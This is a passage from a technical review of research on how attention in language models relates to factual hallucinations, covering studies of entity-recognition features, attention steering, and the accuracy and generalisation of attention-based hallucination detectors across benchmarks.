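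Wu and colleagues also observed ordinary hallucinations in models with all heads intact. When a model invented an answer, its retrieval heads attended mostly to the first token. When it copied from the wrong part of the document, the heads were active but attended to that part. A detector that measures attention to the first token could catch the first kind of error but would probably miss the second.

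### Two routes to a factual error

A model that answers from memory has to retrieve information about the subject before attention can select the right part of it. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024) argue in *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations* that a failure at either step can cause errors. They tested the chat version of Llama 2 7B, Pythia 6.9B and GPT-J on about 80,000 incomplete sentences, such as "The capital city of France is".

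They used the logit lens to read the feed-forward outputs at the last token of the subject. If the correct answer didn't rank in the top 1% of the vocabulary in any layer, they called the mistake an enrichment error, meaning the model had retrieved too little about the subject. Otherwise, they called it an extraction error, meaning the model had retrieved the answer but failed to select it.

| | Llama 2 7B | Pythia 6.9B | GPT-J |
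|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 49.7% | 24.8% | 26.6% |
| Enrichment errors, share of all errors | 22.1% | 30.2% | 67.3% |
| Extraction errors, share of all errors | 77.9% | 69.8% | 32.7% |

The threshold probably counts too many errors as extraction errors. With 32 layers, a word whose rank was random and independent in each layer would have a 28% chance of reaching the top 1% at least once. Ranks in neighboring layers are correlated, which lowers that chance, but common answers, such as the names of large countries, may rank highly for almost any subject. In some supposed extraction errors, the model may therefore have had no useful information about the subject.

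To test whether these parts of the model cause the errors, Yu and colleagues added random noise to the subject's tokens and kept the cases in which the noise made the model favor the correct answer over its original wrong one. They then swapped individual internal outputs between the noisy and original runs to see which ones affected this preference. The paper describes the direction of the swap inconsistently, but a swap in either direction tests whether an output affects the preference. Feed-forward outputs in the lower layers mattered most for enrichment errors, and attention outputs in the upper layers for extraction errors.

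Yu and colleagues did not measure the attention weights on the subject. An attention output also depends on the content those weights multiply, so an extraction error can occur while the model attends strongly to the right name. In extraction errors, the subject was on average more closely associated with the wrong answer than with the correct one (1.69 against 1.17 on their measure). The noise made the model favor the correct answer in 55% of trials with extraction errors and 14% of trials with enrichment errors.

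This suggests that more attention to the name could make some errors worse. If adding noise to a name reduces an error, the intact name may be causing it, as when "Barack Obama" leads the model to give "Chicago" as his birthplace. The model would then need to select a different fact about Obama, and copying more of the same information would not help.

Cheang and colleagues divided errors in a similar way but found that 16% of Llama 3 8B's errors depended strongly on the name, while Yu and colleagues classified 78% of Llama 2 7B's errors as extraction errors. The two studies used different models, questions and criteria. Yu and colleagues tested whether the correct answer was available inside the model, while Cheang and colleagues tested whether the prediction depended on the name. If a model has the correct answer available but guesses wrongly from the rest of the sentence, Yu and colleagues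 would count an extraction error, but Cheang and colleagues would not count the error as dependent on the name.

Yu and colleagues also trained the models to repair both steps. The training strengthened the correct answer in the feed-forward outputs and favored it over the wrong answer in the attention outputs. On reworded versions of training questions from Natural Questions, Llama 2 reached 47.6% accuracy, compared with 41.8% after ordinary training on the same answers. The improvement supports training both steps, but it doesn't show how many errors changing attention alone would repair, because the researchers changed both steps at once and also taught the model the answers.

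### Features that mark a name as known or unknown

*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) provides the clearest evidence on why attention to a name can be weak. It covers basketball players, films, cities and songs in Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. It classifies a name as known if the model gave at least two correct facts about it, and as unknown if the model got every fact wrong.

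They then used sparse autoencoders, networks trained to break a model's internal vector into a small number of features. Each feature is a direction in the model's vector space and often corresponds to a recognizable property. They found some features that were active mostly at the last token of known names and others mostly at the last token of unknown names. In Gemma 2 2B, one unknown-entity feature was active on the invented player Wilson Brown, the misspelling "Michael Joordan", and the invented film *20 Angry Men*.

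The features don't activate on every unfamiliar name. On songs released after the models' training data ended, the main unknown-entity feature was active for 53% of titles in Gemma 2 2B, 55% in Gemma 2 9B and 76% in Llama 3.1 8B. Ferrando and colleagues also found that, in ordinary text, the correlation between a feature's activity and the probability of the word was never above 0.07, so improbable words alone can't explain the features' activity.

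To test what the features do, the researchers added one to the vector at the end of a name:

$$\mathbf{x}_{\text{new}}=\mathbf{x}+\alpha\,\mathbf{d}$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the original vector, $\mathbf{d}$ is the feature's direction and $\alpha$ is the strength of the change. This is called steering.

They asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B 100 questions about unknown entities and also applied the change to the tokens that close the user's instruction. Adding the unknown-entity feature made the model refuse almost every question, for example by saying it lacked the information. The same feature could make it refuse a question about a famous basketball player. Adding the known-entity feature reduced refusals slightly, and in one case the model invented an answer to a question about Wilson Brown that it had previously refused. Refusals fell sharply when the researchers changed the model's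 parameters so that it could no longer produce the unknown-entity feature.

The effects were weaker in the larger models. In Llama 3.1 8B, adding the unknown-entity feature increased refusals, but adding the known-entity feature did not reduce them. A model's tendency to invent an answer therefore doesn't depend only on whether one of these features is active.

Ferrando and colleagues then examined the heads that extract facts about a name. For the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, one such head in Gemma 2 2B raised the probability of "Clippers" and "Raptors", two of his teams. These heads attended more to known names than to unknown ones, which agrees with Yuksekgonul and colleagues' original finding. Adding the unknown-entity feature to a known name lowered this attention, and adding the known-entity feature to an unknown name raised it.

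The researchers compared the effect of each change with that of ten random features added in the same layer at the same strength. They used 100 prompts and averaged attention over the heads in later layers. The table gives the number of comparisons in which the main feature had a significantly larger effect in the expected direction.

| Model | Known feature raised attention | Unknown feature lowered attention |
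|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

In Gemma 2 9B, the main unknown-entity feature had little effect on attention, but the second strongest lowered it significantly in 9 of 10 comparisons. Overall, the results are good evidence that recognizing a name increases attention to it and that failing to recognize a name can reduce attention.

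In at least some cases, weak attention therefore results from the model's unfamiliarity with the name, and more attention would not supply facts the model never stored.

The experiment doesn't show that the change in attention produced the change in refusals. Steering alters the whole vector at the end of the name, which affects both how strongly later heads attend to it and what they copy from it. The model might refuse because those heads copy a signal that means "unknown", even if the attention weights stay the same. To separate these effects, researchers could add the feature while holding the attention weights at their original values, then let the weights change while holding what the heads copy at its original values.

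The refusal and attention tests also used interventions of different strengths. For the Gemma models, $\alpha$ was between 400 and 550 in the refusal tests, about twice the length of the original vector, and 100 in the attention comparisons. The effect on attention therefore doesn't require such extreme changes. But the two sets of results don't show how much attention changed in the particular answers that turned into refusals or fabrications.

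### Directing attention to chosen words

Attention steering changes the attention weights directly instead of changing what the model recognizes. *Tell Your Model Where to Attend* (2023) introduced PASTA, a method that shifts the model's attention toward a part of the prompt the user has marked, for example with asterisks. PASTA requires access to the attention scores but doesn't change the model's parameters. It consistently did better than prompting alone on several kinds of task, which shows that language models don't always make the best use of text already in their prompts.

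More attention to one part of a prompt leaves less for the rest. In the invented Hemingway example, "Ernest Hemingway" has a weight of 0.12 and "1923-1939" has 0.01. If a method triples the weight on the name and rescales the row to sum to 1, the name's weight rises to 0.29 and the dates' weight falls to 0.008. The model may then be more likely to name a Hemingway book from the wrong period. Multiplying the dates' weight by 10 instead, then rescaling, would give the dates 0.09 and the name 0.11, which is probably better for this question.

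The benefit therefore depends on marking the right words. A user can often mark an important instruction or paragraph, but when asking about a long document, the user may want the model to find the relevant paragraph. Marking a paragraph that contains a false or irrelevant claim could make the model more likely to repeat that claim.

Increasing attention to the right words may not be enough to correct an error. If a passage gives Birch's founding year as 2001 and the model pays little attention to that sentence, emphasizing it could help the model copy the year. Guo and colleagues' reweighting test raised accuracy on questions about supplied passages by 5.1 percentage points, which suggests that changing attention can repair some errors of this kind. But if the model already attends to the year and a later feed-forward part replaces it with 1998 from memory, more attention might help only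 by making the copied signal strong enough to outweigh the memory.

When a model answers a question from memory, the answer isn't in the prompt, so emphasizing the entity's name can only increase the use of what the model has already retrieved about it. This may help if the heads that extract facts were attending to something else.

### Ignorance and error despite knowledge

Changing attention could most plausibly fix errors in which the model has the correct answer but fails to use it. *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2024) estimated how common these errors are in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B v0.3, using general knowledge questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions.

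The researchers collected six answers to each question, one by always taking the most likely token and five by sampling. They judged that the model had the knowledge if all six were correct and lacked it if all six were wrong, and they left out questions with mixed results. They then repeated the questions that the model had answered correctly every time, using prompts that might cause it to answer wrongly. Some prompts only asked for accurate answers or presented the question in the style of a particular persona. Others contained typing errors or examples with wrong answers.

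The models gave wrong answers to 4% to 24% of the questions they had previously answered correctly. Even harmless wording caused errors. For example, Mistral 7B correctly placed the Java Trench in the Indian Ocean but answered "Pacific Ocean" when the prompt included an instruction to be truthful.

Simhi and colleagues then tried to correct the errors by adding an instruction to give factual and precise answers regardless of any problems in the text. This corrected 9% to 51% of the errors that the models made despite having the knowledge, but only 0.8% to 3.2% of those caused by missing knowledge. They suspect the few corrections in the second group came from questions they had wrongly classified as unknown.

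The large difference supports separating the two causes, but the instruction itself may not explain all of the improvement. A similar request for factual answers had helped to produce some of the errors. The model had also answered these questions correctly six times out of six, so almost any new wording might restore some of the right answers. Adding an unrelated sentence of the same length would show how many answers change for this reason.

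The two causes are also difficult to tell apart in practice. The classification is easy with six answers and a known correct answer, but a user who asks a new question has neither. Simhi and colleagues trained a classifier on the models' internal vectors to distinguish correct answers, errors despite knowledge, and errors from ignorance. Its accuracy on TriviaQA was about 50% for most prompts and 60% to 70% for prompts containing wrong answers, compared with 33% for random guessing.

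When a model knows the answer but gets it wrong, attention is not necessarily the cause. The prompt may have drawn attention away from "Java Trench", or it may have caused a later feed-forward layer to favor "Pacific". Simhi and colleagues changed only the prompts, so their results show that the model could give the correct answer, but not that more attention to the entity would make it do so.

These questions would still allow a much better test of attention than comparisons between famous and obscure people. Researchers could record the attention weights on "Java Trench" when the model answers correctly, then impose them when a different prompt leads it to answer "Pacific Ocean". If the correct answer returned, a lack of attention to the name would be part of the cause. They could also impose the weights from the wrong answer on the correct run to see whether the error appeared. The name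 and the model's stored knowledge would be the same in both runs, so familiarity could not explain the result.

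## Tests of attention-based detectors on new data

An attention-based detector can be useful even if weak attention doesn't cause the errors it finds, but only if it works on new data and adds information that signals requiring less compute don't provide. Attention statistics add such information in some published comparisons, though often not much. Most detectors lose much of their accuracy when the kind of question changes. No published study appears to have tested on new data whether errors can be predicted from attention to the specific entity needed to answer a question.

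### Checking an answer with a second model

Volodichev and colleagues use a smaller model, which they call a proxy, to read another model's answer. Their proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. A proxy processes the context, question and answer once without generating text, and a logistic regression uses the proxy's internal values to predict whether the context supports the answer.

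This design uses the proxy's attention rather than the author model's, so two models that write the same answer always get the same score. Suppose the author model did not attend to "Birch" in the question but correctly guessed 2001. The proxy finds "2001" next to "Birch" in the passage, and the detector rates the answer as safe. If the author model attended to both words but a later layer changed the year to 1998, the proxy finds no such year in the passage, and the detector flags the answer. Both verdicts are correct, but neither depends on what the author model attended to.

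Results from proxy models show whether a proxy's attention helps to find unsupported text, but they cannot show that neglecting an entity leads to hallucination. Volodichev and colleagues also warn that a small proxy may miss evidence that a larger model used when writing the text.

### What the statistics cost

Modern software computes attention without keeping the weights. FlashAttention, a widely used method, works through each row in blocks and discards each block's weights after using them. But detectors have usually needed the full attention matrix, which for one layer with 32 heads takes about a gigabyte of memory at 4,000 tokens and tens of gigabytes at 16,000 to 32,000.

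Volodichev and colleagues collect the statistics while the blocks pass through. For each answer token, their program keeps the highest score so far, $m$, and two running totals:

$$\ell=\sum_{j\ \text{seen}}e^{s_j-m},\qquad A=\sum_{j\ \text{seen},\ j\in\text{prompt}}e^{s_j-m}$$

Here $s_j$ is the scaled score of token $j$. When the program reaches a higher score, it multiplies both totals by the same correction factor. After the last block, $A/\ell$ is the attention mass on the prompt.

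The same method would give the mass on a required entity if someone marked its tokens. In the "LeBron James plays" row, the scaled scores are 3, 0, 2 and 1. After a first block with the opening marker and "LeBron", $\ell$ is 1.050 and the total for the name is 0.050. The second block raises them to 1.553 and 0.418, so the name's mass is 0.418/1.553 = 0.27, the same as the sum of its two tokens' weights. Volodichev and colleagues did not calculate this measure, although doing so would have added almost no computation.

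Collecting the statistics used by five published detectors from every head and layer of Qwen3 8B added 16% to the processing time for a text of 2,000 tokens and 1.4% for one of 35,000 tokens. For the 0.6B proxy, the increases were about 170% and 6%. The percentages are higher for short texts because the software has a fixed overhead of roughly 50 to 60 milliseconds. They exclude the time needed to run the proxy itself.

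### What attention adds

The researchers tested four proxies on three datasets in which the answer should come from supplied text: the questions in RAGTruth, HaluBench (which has answers from six sources), and TRIVIA+. This gave 12 combinations of dataset and proxy. They compared attention with two signals that any model produces, the internal vectors from a middle layer and the next-token probabilities.

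They used two sets of attention features. The smaller set, which takes less compute, has seven features from the proxy's strongest copying heads. These measure the largest weight in a row, the effective support, the entropy and the attention to the first token. The larger set takes the highest sink scores from every head, as SinkProbe does, and compresses them to 64 numbers. Apart from attention to the first token, neither set records which words received the attention. The lookback ratio was a candidate for the smaller set, but the selection procedure dropped it.

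The table gives the AUROC for the 4B proxy, along with three methods that do not use its internal values.

| Signal | RAGTruth questions | HaluBench | TRIVIA+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies in the answer alone | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Seven cheap attention features | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Sink scores from all heads | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Internal vectors | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Sink scores and internal vectors | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
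| Qwen3 4B, asked for a verdict | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Qwen3.5 9B, asked for a verdict | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.79 |

Adding low-compute attention features significantly raised F1 in 6 of the 12 combinations, four of them on RAGTruth, and never significantly lowered it. On RAGTruth, every proxy gained when these features were added to next-token probabilities alone, a fairly weak baseline. Adding them to internal vectors gave a significant gain in four combinations, two on RAGTruth and two on HaluBench. They gave no significant gain when the classifier already had both vectors and probabilities.

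The count of six is also somewhat generous, because a combination counted if any of several kinds of addition helped, but the researchers corrected for multiple tests separately for each kind.

Some of the gains in F1 may reflect little improvement in detection. With the 0.6B proxy on RAGTruth, adding the features that take little compute to the internal vectors raised F1 from 0.557 to 0.637, but AUROC only from 0.864 to 0.871. F1 depends on a threshold chosen on other data, so the threshold probably fell in a better place while the ranking of answers hardly changed. The gain on HaluBench with the 8B proxy is more convincing because adding sink scores raised AUROC from 0.846 to 0.881.

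The last two rows of the table show results for LLM judges, models that receive the context, question and answer and classify the answer as hallucinated or not. Qwen3.5 9B was the best of nine judges with 4 to 9 billion parameters. The 4B proxy with sink scores and internal vectors had a higher F1 than this judge on HaluBench (0.776 against 0.755) and TRIVIA+ (0.674 against 0.655), but a lower one on RAGTruth (0.566 against 0.623). One version of the 0.6B proxy reached an F1 of 0.637 on RAGTruth, although the judge had a higher AUROC there than any proxy.

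This comparison favors the proxies, because their classifiers were trained on between 2,263 and 4,206 labeled answers from the dataset under test. The judges' prompts included at most eight examples, though the researchers used labeled data to choose the judges' prompts and thresholds. The results support training a small detector when labeled answers of the same kind are available. They don't show how such a detector would compare with a judge on a new kind of question.

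### How a benchmark can mislead

A high AUROC is weak evidence if a classifier can reach it without using the context, as the word-frequency classifier did on HaluBench's unfiltered answers (0.84). Most of these answers come from HaluEval, where correct answers are usually short names and hallucinated ones are long sentences. For the answers from HaluEval, counting the words in each answer gave an AUROC of 0.97.

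Volodichev and colleagues removed the link between answer length and hallucination in HaluEval by keeping equal numbers of correct and hallucinated answers at every length, which left 1,108 of the 10,000 answers. Length then had an AUROC of 0.50 on HaluEval and 0.59 on HaluBench as a whole, but word frequencies still reached 0.66. The seven low-compute attention features did no better than word frequencies, even though the proxy model was given the context.

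Answer length can affect attention features too, especially those that take a maximum or minimum over the answer. Suppose each token has a 10% chance of producing a weight above 0.9 in some head. The chance that an answer contains at least one such weight is then 41% for 5 tokens and 99% for 50 tokens. On RAGTruth, where hallucinated answers tend to be longer, length alone had an AUROC of about 0.7. The features that take little compute reached 0.84 to 0.86, so they must contain information beyond length. In contrast, surface cues such as length accounted for most of the success of Li and colleagues' detector for knowledge graphs.

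Mixing tasks creates another shortcut. In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) re-examined ReDeEP's results on RAGTruth, which combines questions, news summaries and business descriptions. The business descriptions contain far more hallucinations than the other two. The table gives ReDeEP's AUROC on each task and on all three together.

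| Model | Descriptions | Questions | Summaries | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.75 |

For every model, the combined figure is higher than that for any single task. A rule that flagged every description and nothing else had an AUROC of 0.71 for Llama 2 7B, close to ReDeEP's 0.73. In the test set, about 82% of this model's descriptions contained hallucinations, compared with about 35% of its answers and summaries. With equal numbers of descriptions, answers and summaries, the rule flags 54% of the hallucinated responses and 12% of the others. The AUROC of a yes/no rule is the average of the share of hallucinated responses it flags (54%) and the share of other responses it leaves unflagged (88%), which gives 0.71.

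ReDeEP may not use this shortcut, but the combined score does not rule it out. A linear probe identified the descriptions perfectly from the model's internal vectors, so the vectors contain the information needed for the shortcut. The results for individual tasks are much weaker, and they better indicate how well ReDeEP would detect errors within one application. Volodichev and colleagues avoided the problem by using only the questions from RAGTruth.

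### Moving a detector to another domain

Volodichev and colleagues also tested whether published detectors work on sources they were not tuned for. They fed Qwen3 8B the answers from HaluBench's six sources, which include questions about COVID-19, medical research and financial filings. For each source, they chose a detector's settings using the other five and measured its AUROC on that source.

INTRYGUE adjusts the entropy of the next-token probabilities according to how strongly copying heads attend to a single sink token. The researchers also tested this sink measure on its own. LLM-Check averages the logarithm of each token's attention weight on itself. RAUQ needs no tuning. The tested version of Lookback Lens averages the ratios of at most ten heads instead of training a classifier on the ratios of all heads.

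| Detector | RAGTruth | CovidQA | PubMedQA | FinanceBench | DROP | HaluEval | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAUQ | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| INTRYGUE | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| Sink measure alone | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.91 | 0.67 |
| LLM-Check | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| TOHA | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
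| Lookback Lens variant | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.53 |

Each source has only 138 to 166 test answers, so the 95% intervals are wide (median ±0.09). The differences among the top three detectors' means are negligible. The gap of about 0.1 between these three detectors and the others is probably real, since an average over six independent sources would have an interval of roughly ±0.04.

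INTRYGUE's scores varied widely around their mean. It was excellent on HaluEval and RAGTruth but worse than guessing on DROP, whose questions often require counting or arithmetic. No detector did much better than guessing on FinanceBench. Someone who wants to use INTRYGUE on a new collection of documents would therefore need labeled answers about those documents to find out whether it works at all.

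Choosing heads on a single source was even riskier. The Lookback Lens variant had an AUROC of 0.88 on RAGTruth when the researchers chose its heads on that dataset, but 0.31, much worse than guessing, when they chose them on CovidQA. The full Lookback Lens may be less affected because it can give each head its own coefficient.

Of the three best detectors, RAUQ uses attention to the previous token and the other two use attention to sinks. None of them measures attention to the evidence or the entities in the question. The Lookback Lens variant, which measures attention to the prompt as a whole, had the lowest mean.

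Detectors that use internal vectors can also fail on new data. Dubanowska and colleagues trained or tuned several detectors on RAGTruth and tested them on SQuAD with Llama 2 7B. ReDeEP, simple probes and more complex classifiers all had an overall AUROC between 0.48 and 0.55. Part of the drop may come from the labels, because human annotators marked the errors in RAGTruth while Llama 3 70B judged the SQuAD answers. But ReDeEP also fell from 0.62 to 0.50 on the Dolly dataset, with the same labels, when the researchers used its RAGTruth settings.

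### A direction in the internal vectors

O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Direction of Truth*, found a signal in a model's internal vectors that does carry over between datasets. They had an observer model read a source text followed by a continuation, then trained a linear probe on the observer's vector at the final full stop to predict whether the source supported the last sentence. The probe had an F1 of 0.99 on CNN/DailyMail and 0.97 on XSum, 5 to 8 points above Lookback Lens. When they trained the probe on one news dataset and tested it on the other, it lost little accuracy. Lookback Lens also transferred to some extent.

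The researchers then traced which parts of Gemma 2 9B produced the probe's score by multiplying each part's output by the gradient of the score with respect to that output. Contributions from the feed-forward parts followed the same pattern on three datasets. For a probe on layer 10, layers 7 and 8 raised the hallucination score and layer 9 lowered it. The attention heads' contributions fluctuated around zero, and the most important heads differed between datasets.

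The vector at the full stop can reflect a conflict with the source only if attention brought information about the source to that position, so this result doesn't show that attention was irrelevant. Contributions from individual heads may also cancel out when averaged over examples that concern different parts of a text. The result does suggest that a fixed list of heads is a less reliable basis for a detector than the combined vector.

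The two datasets in the transfer test were also similar. Both contained news articles, and a GPT-4.1 model wrote the hallucinated sentences in both, following the same instruction to add a made-up detail. The probe may have learned to recognize that kind of sentence. On ContraTales, a set of stories with logical contradictions, such as a bald man going for a haircut, the probe's F1 fell to 0.75, even though the researchers had trained it on that dataset. Lookback Lens scored 0.48 on the same stories.

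The probe may partly measure repetition. When the researchers applied it to a million passages of ordinary text, the passages with the lowest hallucination scores were full of repeated phrases. When they pushed Gemma 2 2B's vectors strongly toward low scores as it wrote summaries, 35% of the summaries contained hallucinations, compared with 86% when they pushed in the opposite direction. However, 84% of the summaries written with the push toward low scores contained long repetitions. A direction that separates repeated from new material would be good at finding invented details in news summaries but, like TOHA's measure of novelty, less useful for finding errors copied from the passage.

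### Applying a detector to a new model

Bar-Shalom and colleagues designed their detector, LEMON, to work on new models without new training, even though matching heads can have different numbers in different models. Reordering the heads in a layer, along with the corresponding parts of the output matrix, does not change the model's output. A head's number is therefore arbitrary, and LEMON gives the same score whatever order the heads are in. It treats layer numbers similarly, although this is only an approximation because layers have to run in sequence.

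LEMON uses the same kind of attention graph as CHARM and adds the probability of each answer token. Bar-Shalom and colleagues tested it on each of six models, with 3 to 13 billion parameters, after training it on the other five. The table gives the average AUROC for individual tokens on RAGTruth's three tasks.

| Detector | AUROC on the unseen model |
|---|---|
| CHARM | 0.48 |
| Probe on internal vectors | 0.51 |
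| Lookback Lens | 0.52 |
| Lookback Lens with matched heads | 0.57 |
| Token probability, no training | 0.60 |
| LEMON, probabilities only | 0.65 |
| LEMON, attention only | 0.66 |
| LEMON, both | 0.69 |

Lookback Lens and CHARM performed near chance, although both can work well on the model that supplied their training data. LEMON beat plain token probability by about 0.10, with half of the gain coming from better processing of the probabilities and half from attention. The gain from attention is modest but useful, given that LEMON had no labeled answers from the model under test.

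The researchers then tested LEMON on ten other models and two new datasets, Mu-SHROOM and PsiloQA, in which models answer from memory. Its average AUROC was 0.68, compared with 0.54 for token probability. The tests used at most 100 answers per model, and LEMON did worse than token probability on Phi-4-mini.

This is the best evidence that different models and kinds of question share some attention pattern associated with hallucination. LEMON doesn't show what that pattern is. Its inputs are attention weights and probabilities without the words, so they don't show whether a heavily attended token was the name in the question.

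### Errors that follow strong associations

A detector can also fail on new data because the errors have a different cause. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, created profiles of 20,000 invented people and controlled how often a surname determined an attribute such as birthplace. They trained models on some of the people and asked them about others. As the link between surname and attribute became stronger, every detector they tested got worse, including an attention score and a linear probe. A model that has learned to associate surnames ending in "kov" with Russia will confidently say that a new person with such a surname was born in Russia.

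The trend was similar for GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B, two open models from 2025, on a set of short factual questions. When the entities in the question and the model's answer were among the pairs that appeared most often in the same Wikipedia articles, most detectors were barely better than chance.

These errors resemble the misleading associations that Cheang and colleagues studied, where attention to the name was about as strong as in correct answers. The model may attend closely to the surname because it suggests the wrong birthplace. Wang and colleagues did not measure this, but it would explain why an attention detector that works on random guesses fails on such errors.

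### Labels for individual entities

Most benchmarks label a whole answer as right or wrong, so a detector can get credit for flagging an answer because of a word that was correct. *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?* (Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues, 2025) introduces HalluEntity, a dataset that labels each part of an answer separately. In the sentence "He was born on March 9, 1941, in Ramos Mejia", for example, the date is correct but the place is wrong. The dataset contains 157 biographies written by ChatGPT, divided into 18,785 short units, of which 15% are hallucinated.

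These labels show where errors occur and whether a detector finds them. Hallucinated words made up 9% of the first six words of a sentence and 36% of the last six. People's names were wrong less often than most other named entities, probably because each prompt already included one.

Yeh and colleagues compared five uncertainty scores, using 17 other models to read the biographies. With Llama 3 8B, the probability of the words had an AUROC of 0.57, and the best score, Focus, reached 0.78. Focus adds to each word's uncertainty a share of the uncertainty of earlier words, weighted by attention:

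$$y_i=h_i+0.9\sum_{j<i}w_{ij}\,y_j$$

Here $h_i$ is the word's own uncertainty and $w_{ij}$ is its share of attention to word $j$. If a date has an uncertainty of 1, and 80% of its attention goes to a club name with an uncertainty of 3 and the rest to words with no uncertainty, its score rises to 1 + 0.9 × 2.4 = 3.16. This scoring helped find errors late in a sentence but also caused more false alarms there.

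It is unclear how much of Focus's advantage comes from attention. Focus also sets the score of every word that is not a keyword to zero. Because HalluEntity labels ordinary words such as "he" and "on" as correct, this filter alone should raise the AUROC considerably. Testing a version with the filter but without attention would separate the two effects.

HalluEntity labels the entities in the answer but doesn't identify which entity in the prompt each one depends on. This matters little in a biography, because nearly everything depends on the person's name. But testing attention to the required entity in a question about Birch's founding year would need a label that links the year in the answer to "Birch" in the question.

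The SAT Probe measures attention to the specific required entity. Yuksekgonul and colleagues and Cheang and colleagues both tested that signal, but they trained and tested their probes on the same kinds of questions. The obvious next test would be to train such a probe on questions about birth years, for example, and apply it unchanged to questions about film directors or founding dates.
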